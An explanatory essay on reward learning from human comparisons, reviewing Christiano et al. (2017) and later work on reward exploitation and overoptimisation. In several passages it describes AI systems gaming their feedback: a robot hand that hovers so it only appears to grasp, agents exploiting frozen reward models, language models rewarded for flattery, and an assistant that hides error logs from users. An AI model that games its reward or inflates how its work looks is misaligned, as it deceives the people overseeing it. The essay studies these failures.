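| Seaquest | Shooting fish and submarines, rescuing divers, keeping enough air | Close in the end, but slower |
| Qbert | Changing the colour of blocks without falling or meeting enemies | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | Breaking blocks without dropping the ball | Never equal, with a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
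| Space Invaders | Shooting enemy ships without getting shot | Never equal, but often passed the first level |
| Enduro | Passing cars without being passed | Hard to learn with either |

The paper gives inconsistent numbers of synthetic labels for the Atari experiments. It first lists 350, 700 or 1,400, the same numbers as for the robots, but later discusses results with 3,300 and tests with 5,500. The larger numbers are probably right, and the smaller ones were probably left over from the robot section. Human labels often did about as well as 40 percent fewer synthetic ones, which fits the larger numbers because 3,300 is 40 percent less than 5,500.

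On most games, people's answers led to similar or slightly worse play than the same number of answers from the program. Christiano and colleagues suggest that play was worse because contractors made mistakes, applied different standards within the same run, and worked at uneven rates. When many answers come in one afternoon, they cover only what the agent was doing then. Better scheduling could fix the uneven rates, but not the mistakes.

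On Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of blocks, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think that clips of less than two seconds may have been too confusing to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say that the system "failed to work at all" on a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout. The paper's Breakout scores of 20 and 50, which came from synthetic labels, are hard to reconcile with this unless they meant the run with human answers.

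In Enduro, an agent choosing actions at random rarely passes another car, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from. The program's comparisons had the same problem, because it could tell two clips apart only when their scores differed. The contractors also favoured progress towards passing a car, so their answers rewarded the agent for getting closer. The agent trained on their answers outperformed the same learning algorithm trained on the true score.

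However, people's help may have mattered only because this algorithm explored poorly. Christiano and colleagues note that DQN (deep Q-network), a different algorithm that learns the value of each action, achieved a comparable result when trained on the ordinary score.

### Goals that had no score

The team also trained three new behaviours for which they had no reward function. They gave all the feedback themselves and judged success by watching the agents.

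Christiano et al. (2017) taught the one-legged Hopper to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons. They used 800 to teach Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg. Each took less than an hour. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 comparisons to teach an agent to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. The agent kept almost exactly even for a substantial part of each episode, although changes in the background confused it.

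The longer version of the paper describes these as behaviours for which it is unclear how to write a suitable reward by hand. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the laboratory's own announcement, includes a hand-written reward for the backflip:

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)

Here b is the speed of backward rotation, h is the robot's height, s is its backward speed along the ground, and v is the sum of the motor commands, each multiplied by the speed of its joint. Rotating backwards therefore earns more reward when the robot is high up and its motors are driving the movement. The formula took two hours to write and worked, but OpenAI considered the resulting flip "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on comparisons.

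Using comparisons therefore saved about an hour and, in the team's opinion, produced a better flip. This is a real achievement, but a smaller one than teaching a behavior nobody could specify. The researchers also knew how the reward model worked and what kinds of answers would improve it, so their successes on new goals are not evidence that non-experts could have taught the same behaviors.

### Taking the method apart

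Christiano and colleagues then removed one component at a time to see which ones mattered. A program answered every comparison in these tests, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game, so human labeling errors could not explain the differences.

Collecting all the answers at the start caused the most striking failure. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to win any, which led to extremely long rallies of repeated movements. The early clips came from an untrained player, which presumably lost nearly every point. A reward model fitted to such clips can learn to penalize missing the ball without learning to reward beating the opponent. Leike and colleagues add that, once the feedback stops, the model may overestimate the reward in situations nobody has judged. All of the roughly 5,000 answers in this test were correct, so more careful judging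 could not have prevented the rallies.

Choosing questions at random, instead of by disagreement between the three reward models, improved performance on some tasks. The test with only one reward model also used random questions, because disagreement requires more than one model. Judging the effect of the extra models therefore requires comparing this test with the one that used three models and random questions. The paper plots the results of using one model and of removing the penalty on large weights, but does not discuss either.

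On the robot tasks, Christiano et al. also replaced clips with single frames. The agents did much worse and would have needed significantly more comparisons to match those trained on clips. Two ordinary clips together contain 30 to 120 steps of behaviour, while two single frames contain two. Longer clips were more useful per clip for training the reward model, but less useful per frame.

The best clip length depends on how quickly people can judge clips. In early experiments, cutting clips to less than one or two seconds did not noticeably reduce the time people took to judge them. If a half-second clip and a 1.5-second clip each take four seconds to judge, the longer clip provides more information for the same effort. On Atari, longer clips were also often easier to judge because they gave more context.

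The last test addressed a question that Daniel and colleagues had raised in 2014, whether comparisons or scores work better. Instead of learning from judgments about which clip was better, the reward model received the exact total reward of each clip and learned to predict it. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the totals determine the comparisons and contain more information.

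Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards varied so much in size. Suppose three clips have true totals of 0, 1 and 100. If the model predicts 90 for the best clip, the squared error is 100. If it swaps the other two, predicting 1 and 0, their squared errors total only 2. Training therefore mainly corrects the value of the best clip and does little to fix the order of the other two. With these same predictions, a model trained on comparisons already ranks the best clip first, so training works almost entirely on the pair in the wrong order.

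On Atari, the team reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, which removed this difficulty, and neither form of feedback was consistently better. The result on the robot tasks may therefore reflect the squared-error loss as much as any inherent weakness of scores. The test also used perfect scores from a program rather than from people. Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give them consistently than scores, but they report no measurements of this.

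### The price of an answer

The contractors' 5,500 comparisons on an Atari game covered

5,500 × 2 clips × 25 steps = 275,000 steps.

A training run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps per second. People saw about 5 hours of this, or 0.55 percent. The paper's abstract correctly gives the share as "less than 1%". A different abstract, in the conference's online record, gives about 0.1 percent, as does DeepMind's announcement. That figure would fit a run with about 1,000 comparisons. For the backflip, people compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which is 45 minutes out of about 70 hours of simulated experience, or 1.1 percent.

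Christiano and colleagues also say that learning a reward model reduces the interaction people have to handle by a factor of roughly 1,000. The factor is about 180 if measured by the share of Atari play that people saw, and closer to 10,000 if measured by the number of answers they gave, which was about one for every 9,000 steps. Either reduction makes human feedback practical in a setting where watching everything would take months of working days.

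Contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question. At that rate, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes and 5,500 take 4.6 to 7.6 hours. The paper gives five hours as the upper limit, which is near the fast end of this range. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing on a rented machine with one graphics processor cost about $25. They conclude that reducing the number of answers further would bring diminishing returns. But labour made up nearly 60 percent of the total, and halving the number of answers would have cut the cost of a run from $61 to $43. The estimate leaves out the cost of recruiting contractors and of failed runs. The published version omits both the cost estimate and the conclusion about diminishing returns.

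Much of the saving in human time came from using short clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, but used less than ten times as much human time.

### Repeating the experiments

OpenAI released its own implementation of the method, RL-Teacher. OpenAI's *Gathering Human Feedback* describes a reward model that can work with any agent, an example agent, and a web page where people compare clips.

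Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the system from Christiano et al. (2017) as a side project. His code, *learning from human preferences*, trained one agent to play Pong from synthetic labels and another to stay level with other cars in Enduro from human labels. Training the Enduro agent took about two and a half hours, including an hour to collect 500 human preferences about random driving. He used a version of Enduro with a time limit that kept the weather from changing.

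Rahtz managed this with a single reward model and randomly chosen questions asked at a constant rate, without a penalty on large weights or an allowance for random answers. The features he left out were evidently not essential for simple tasks. In his early experiments, training was more likely to succeed when questions were chosen at random. He wondered whether asking about the clips on which the reward models disagree wastes answers on strange cases when they would be more useful on common ones.

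Rahtz's Pong agent also offers some support for the disputed explanation of the 1,400-label result. Pong awards points only when a rally ends, and the program had compared clips by points alone, but the learned reward seemed to rise slightly whenever the agent hit the ball. Rahtz noticed this by watching a graph, so it is suggestive at best. He also doubted how much his Enduro experiment showed about generalisation, because the answers covered nearly every position a car could take on the track and the network might have memorised them.

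His account of the project, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, suggests that the method takes more time and money than it first appears. He expected to need three months but took eight, and spent about $850 on computing. For two of those months, training failed because of a mistake in scaling the images and rewards, even though the reward model predicted comparisons well, so accurate predictions do not guarantee that the agent can learn from the model. Later, he repeated a successful run on his simplest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and found that the same settings worked only one time in three. The 2017 human-feedback results, each from a single run, therefore seem rather weak evidence for both the successes and the failure on Qbert.

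Cao and colleagues later went back to five simulated robot tasks with 1,400 labels and used a statistical model to predict some of the answers, aiming to save more human effort. Agents trained with 30 percent predicted answers did as well as or better than the alternatives, including a version with 50 percent. They estimate that this saves 7 minutes per experiment, assuming a person takes one second per answer. At the speed of the 2017 contractors, the 420 predicted answers would take a person 21 to 35 minutes.

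In much of the 2017 evidence, a program answered the comparisons instead of people. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compares a program's answers with a crowd's on simulated standing, walking and running. The program was a good substitute only in some circumstances. But policies trained on the two sets of answers could perform similarly even when the answers did not agree closely, which fits the 2017 finding that people's imperfect answers were often nearly as useful as the program's.

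The closest follow-up was *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), whose team included three of the original researchers. They used nine games, six of them from the 2017 set, with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. They mainly studied adding demonstrations, but they also ran the 2017 method without them, with a version of DQN in place of the original learning algorithm. The scores differed significantly from those of 2017, so the choice of algorithm evidently matters a good deal. They too found that choosing questions by disagreement was no better than choosing at random, and that choosing by disagreement slowed training.

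Their results also weaken the claim that people improve on the true reward by encouraging progress. With demonstrations included, contractors' answers led to better results than synthetic ones only in BeamRider. Results were about as good in most games and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a lot of exploration, the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, much as in Enduro, but this often trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Enduro, agents beat the team's human expert in every condition, including with synthetic labels, although the expert played rather poorly.

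Qbert no longer stood out as a failure. Over 25 steps, the reward learned from people did not reflect details such as whether the agent had covered one block or two, which supports the idea that short clips of this game are hard to judge. But over 1,000 steps, it tracked the true score well. Confusing clips may therefore not be the whole reason for the 2017 result, though the new agents also had help from demonstrations.

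Ibarz and colleagues ran a stricter version of the test in which feedback stops. They froze the reward model from the end of a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This model had been trained on clips of good play as well as bad, so it should have been a better guide than one fitted only to early clips. But the new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, and it did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Hero, where it found behaviour that the model rated ever more highly while its real score collapsed. When feedback continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting exploitation of this kind.

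## Where comparisons fail to convey what a person wants

Continuing to ask people for comparisons is a fairly good remedy for the exploitation that Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models. But more comparisons don't help if the person can't see what the robot is doing, if the clip ends before the consequences arrive, or if the people answering want different things. And when a standard task goes well, somebody had usually already written down the goal.

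### Behaviour that nobody has judged

Comparisons cover only behaviour that the agent has already shown. Training then moves the agent towards whatever the reward model rates higher, including some behaviour unlike anything in the clips, where the model's predictions are partly guesswork. The agent tends to seek out behaviour that the model overrates and avoid behaviour that it underrates. So the model overrates the agent's behaviour on average, even if its errors across all behaviour average out to zero.

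Ibarz and colleagues tried to widen the range of behavior in the clips by using demonstrations. An agent that explores at random produces clips that are nearly all alike, so a person can convey very little by comparing them. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to copy the expert, so that even its early clips showed some competent play, and then trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons. In some runs, the system also generated comparisons by pairing the agent's early clips with the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

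Demonstrations helped most in games where a player has to explore for a long time before scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. Demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. But they did not make the reward model safe to optimise. Both games were among the three in which new agents trained on a frozen reward model learned the wrong behaviour.

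When a program made the comparisons, the predicted reward generally followed the true score over 1,000 steps, but less closely over 25 steps. Ibarz and colleagues think this looser fit let agents exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gives reward when the agent reaches for a key, just before it picks the key up, the agent can keep collecting reward by reaching and drawing back, without ever picking up the key.

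Ibarz and colleagues wrote only half a page about the frozen models. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues made the same test the main subject of *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, because it supplies the clips. The relearner is a new agent that trains from scratch with the finished reward model.

In their test on the simulated Half-Cheetah robot, a program answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, spread over 50 rounds. The team varied how long the sampler trained between rounds, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each. When the sampler trained longer, it performed better, but the relearners performed worse.

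McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the mix of clips explains the result. A sampler trained for 8 million steps runs well for most of that time, so nearly all its clips show good running, while the 1-million-step sampler produced clips of every quality. A new agent starts out clumsy, and a reward model fitted mostly to good running has little basis for scoring clumsy movements. On a small grid with a single goal, however, extra training of the sampler did not make the relearners noticeably worse.

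This may not matter to someone who only wants a robot that runs, because they can keep the sampler and throw the reward model away. McKinney and colleagues accept this, but they argue that such a method has learned a policy with the reward model as an aid, and shouldn't count as having learned what the person wants. The difference matters in practice when someone wants to reuse the reward model with a stronger learning algorithm or a different type of agent.

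In their second experiment, the relearners' results depended on a small design choice, whether the reward model was a single network or the average of five. The agent moved on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, divided by a wall with a gap two squares wide, and earned reward for staying in the inner half. Samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer half. With a single network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With the average of five, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same either way, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference.

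Averaging helped because the networks' errors in the outer half differed. Suppose the best inner square is worth 10, and one network's estimates for 200 unvisited squares scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 4. If the estimates are independent, the highest will typically be about 11, so the agent will go there. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 and the highest estimate to about 5, so the agent stays inside.

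### How far continued questioning helps

In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, exploits did not last while feedback continued, because people could prefer other clips once the exploits appeared often enough in the agent's play. The correction came late, however, because contractors gave feedback about every six hours and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps in between. That delay is harmless in a simulator but might not be on a real robot. The system also picked clips at random, so an exploit that appears in one clip in a hundred would appear in only about one comparison in fifty.

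With language models, researchers usually call the problem overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the score from a fixed reward model usually keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it rises for a time and then often falls.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how much it helps to collect comparisons repeatedly. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, fitted a new reward model and trained the policy on it. A model with 7 billion parameters made the comparisons in place of human judges, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters. Overoptimisation tended to shrink from round to round. In most versions of the method, the gains became smaller after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained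 after the fourth in all versions.

Keeping the comparisons from every round worked far better than alternatives such as training only on the newest ones. This gives some reason to doubt the 2017 practice of keeping only the latest 3,000 answers on Atari, although the tasks are very different. Wolf and colleagues also found that when training continued from the previous round's policy, it often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Restarting from the original model each time was more reliable but limited how far training could go.

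Collecting more comparisons of the same kind may not help when the error is in the data. If the better answers also tend to be longer, a reward model can fit the comparisons by rewarding length. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists wordiness, an agreeable tone and flattery among these shortcuts, and proposes a training method that makes reward models depend on them less. In its tests, the method made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task and the trained policies less reliant on shortcuts.

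The problem was still open in October 2026, when Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues published *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score kept rising, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns that the reward model scored highly spread to most answers, and even to the language models' written reasoning, which it did not score directly. To counter this, they had a language model read samples of the output during training and write penalties for undesirable habits that seemed to earn reward. A second step applied these penalties to every answer. Training could then continue for longer, with better results.

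Baldo and colleagues found that the penalties still helped after they had retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered. This suggests that collecting judgements about known habits is not enough by itself, because further training may bring out others. It also means that part of the goal is again stated in words, this time written by a machine.

### What the judge can see

The 2017 team ran into a different kind of failure with a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. People judged the hand from video, and according to OpenAI's announcement, *Learning from human preferences*, it moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI reports that the team dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth.

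Asking people more questions about the same video would have made things worse, because the reward model already predicted their choices correctly and every new answer confirmed that the trick was good. Researchers who already knew about the trick fixed the problem by changing what the judges could see. A judge has an advantage over a designer because the judge only has to notice the napkin sliding over the crumbs, but that advantage is lost when the camera is placed where it can't show this.

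Training can favour a hand that hovers in front of an object over one that grasps it, even if people are suspicious. In a made-up example, a real grasp is worth 1 and hovering is worth 0. The two look the same, and the judge thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the object is in the hand, so the judge values both at 0.8. Real attempts to grasp succeed 60 percent of the time, and failures are obvious.

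| What the robot does | True average value | Average value as it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to grasp the object | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Hovers in front of it | 0 | 0.80 |

If a more sceptical judge puts the chance at 30 percent, the values in the last column fall to 0.18 and 0.30. Hovering still scores higher, because it is easier than grasping and the judge marks down real grasps just as much.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out a general theory of such cases. The judge sees an observation o, forms a belief B about which course of events s produced it, and values the observation at

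Ĝ(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s),

where G(s) is the true return. The judge then compares two observations by the logistic formula, with Ĝ in place of the return. Ordinary preference learning assumes that the judge saw everything. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited answers it learns Ĝ and trains the agent to look good.

Lang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. In deceptive inflation, the agent scores better by increasing the judge's average overestimate of its performance. The hovering hand is an example. In overjustification, the agent gives up some real value to keep the judge from underestimating its performance. Both definitions depend on the judge's errors and the returns, so they don't assume anything about the agent's intentions. Lang and colleagues prove that if one policy looks best but isn't, and a truly best policy doesn't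 look best, then the first must show at least one of these harms compared with the second.

Their examples concern an assistant that installs software while the user reads a log. In one, the assistant can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second of two packages, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. A trusting user who tends to assume that it was skipped will teach the assistant to hide errors. In the other, a successful installation normally leaves no message. A suspicious user who takes the lack of a message to mean that nothing was installed will teach the assistant to produce long logs that the user doesn't want to read.

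An obvious reply is to build the judge's limited view into the method, so that it interprets each answer in the light of what the person believed. This works only if the answers contain enough information. In the grasping example, an answer about the ambiguous video reveals only that

0.8 × (value of grasping) + 0.2 × (value of hovering) = 0.8,

taking an obviously empty hand as 0. Values of 1 and 0 satisfy this equation, and so do 0 and 4, which would make hovering the whole aim. A second video with depth lines, in which people can see that the hand is only hovering, gives a second equation and settles the matter.

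Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four small versions of the software examples, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew. In all four, the ordinary method failed to find the best policy. The method that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck because the judge's answers had left several goals possible. They also proved that when the answers determine the goal, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in what the system learns.

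However, nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer or a robot. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead models the judge as having beliefs about a few features of the behaviour, such as whether the hand holds the ball. Given that the judge believed the hand held the ball, the system can attribute the approval to grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré prove that the judge's answers determine the judge's goal if the judge's beliefs vary enough across observations, as with the two equations above.

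Lang and Forré propose using large pretrained models to represent what a judge believes, without needing an exact list of the judge's features, but they report no experiments with people. The problem is no longer limited to cameras. They cite 2024 work by Wen and others in which language models misled people with little time or expertise into thinking that answers and computer programs were better than they were.

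### What a short clip leaves out

A judge may see everything in a clip correctly and still miss what matters, because it happens after the clip ends. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before its air runs out. None of the agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained learned to surface, even when a program with access to the score made every comparison.

They give two reasons why the agent did not learn to surface. The comparisons led to only a small penalty for the end of a game, and an agent that stayed down could make up for it with the extra time it spent shooting. Comparisons also didn't capture how much more it is worth to bring a full load of divers to the surface than to shoot an enemy. A clip that earns 10 points loses in the same way to a clip that earns 11 and to one that earns 100. The reward model can learn the difference only from a chain of comparisons that includes clips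 with rewards in between, and its training data may not contain one. A submarine rising through empty water probably also loses to most clips with any shooting in them.

The best average score from comparisons and demonstrations together was around 500 in one set of runs, while the same learning algorithm reached 12,400 with the true score. Ibarz and colleagues point out that it is not quite fair to compare these scores, because the reward model had feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's experience.

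People can sometimes fill in what a clip leaves out. OpenAI reported in 2017 that agents trained with human feedback learned to value oxygen in Seaquest, presumably because the contractors knew that a submarine without air was in trouble. But when people reward what usually leads to success, the agent may pursue that instead of success. In Pong and Breakout, the person in the 2018 experiments prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Dropping the ball was then sometimes the agent's best option, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the person penalized deaths, which the game's score ignores, and the agent became passive.

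These people considered what they expected to happen after the clip, as the regret model of preferences assumes. But the reward model treated their expectations as the value of the present step. Longer clips would leave less to guess but take more time to judge, a trade-off that Assmus and colleagues analysed in 2026. Even a complete record isn't always enough to judge by. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted mathematical proof, which a judge can read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct.

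### When the answers conflict

The contractors in the 2018 experiments gave wrong answers 5 to 10 percent of the time, while the reward model's allowance for random answers covered an error rate of about 5 percent. To test the effect of such mistakes, Ibarz and colleagues added errors to a program's answers at different rates. Error rates like the contractors' made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game, most pairs of clips contain no reward, so the system gets few informative answers and each mistake matters more.

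Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of real disagreement. Suppose 60 percent of the people judging a table-wiping robot want it to be fast, 40 percent want it to be gentle, and nobody ever makes a mistake. A reward model fitted to all their answers gives the fast clip a total reward that is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, higher than the gentle clip's. One person who hardly minds either way, but chooses the fast clip 60 percent of the time, would produce the same reward. The agent will wipe fast in both cases, although in the first it disappoints 40 percent of the people every time. More answers from the same group will only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

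If each answer were labeled with the person who gave it, the system could fit a separate reward for each person or group, but it would still need a way to decide whom to follow. Lang and colleagues point to separate lines of research on raters with different hidden preferences and on raters whose answers depend on a changing state, similar to a mood. They themselves assume a single judge with fixed wishes, which they consider reasonable when a written policy guides the judges.

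The 2017 contractors had written instructions of that kind. These probably made their answers more consistent, and in 2025 Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that training and wording can significantly change how people compare clips. But the person who writes the instructions settles the disagreement in advance, so the agent learns that person's view of good driving or good wiping.

### Goals that were already written down

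The 2017 instructions to human evaluators stated the goal of each benchmark task, so success on those tasks is weak evidence that comparisons can convey goals nobody has stated. The tasks with known rewards were also easier to judge than many real tasks, because researchers had designed them so that a formula over positions, speeds or points would capture what mattered.

Known rewards are still very useful for finding faults. Ibarz and colleagues list four possible causes of a poor score: the reward model doesn't fit the answers, the agent fails to maximise the learned reward, the person makes mistakes, or the person wants something other than a high score. Only the first two can apply when a program answers from the known reward, so comparing those results with results from human answers helps to isolate the other two, provided the true score is available.

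The last of these causes also shows that a low score can mislead. The person who marked down deaths in Montezuma's Revenge may have wanted a careful player. A passive agent would then have followed that wish rather closely but still scored poorly on the benchmark. So neither a high score nor a low one proves whether an agent has learned an unstated wish.

The new behaviours of 2017 are better evidence, because the environment had no reward for them. But Christiano and colleagues say that for such tasks they start from a goal expressed in natural language, ask a person to judge the agent by it, and then present videos of the result. Contractors even had written instructions for staying level with other cars in Enduro. They were told to avoid both passing and being passed, and the written instructions also covered an empty road, where having no other cars around "is OK too".

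The comparisons may have added information about how to perform the behaviour. OpenAI's team saw elegance in the backflip trained on comparisons, but their hand-written formula did not include it, so their answers may have conveyed some of what they liked without anyone describing it. This is the most direct evidence from 2017 that comparisons can convey more than a written goal, but it rests on one behaviour and on the opinion of the people who had trained it.

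Written goals and comparisons can also be combined. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a person's written reward and uses comparisons to learn a correction, which it adds for particular transitions from one state to the next. In the crumb example, the written reward of 1 for each crumb that disappears is wrong only when the napkin covers all three. Adding −3 for that transition fixes the reward without changing the rest of the formula. On a set of tasks designed to tempt agents into reward exploitation, this approach needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. Those tasks also had a known true reward, so the result is about efficiency and does not address whether comparisons can convey unstated wishes.

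According to Baldo and colleagues, reinforcement learning for language models has moved from reward models trained on people's preferences towards verifiable rewards, such as those given when a program checks the answer to a mathematical problem. People's comparisons are most needed for work that no program can check, such as counselling or fiction. A benchmark for that kind of work is also somebody's attempt to write down what good work is.

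In a more direct test, people who know what they like but haven't described it would train one agent by comparisons and another from the best description they could write in the same time. They would then judge complete runs of both without knowing which was which. The backflip experiment included most of these steps, but the formula took longer than the comparisons, and the same team wrote the formula, made the comparisons and decided which flip was better.
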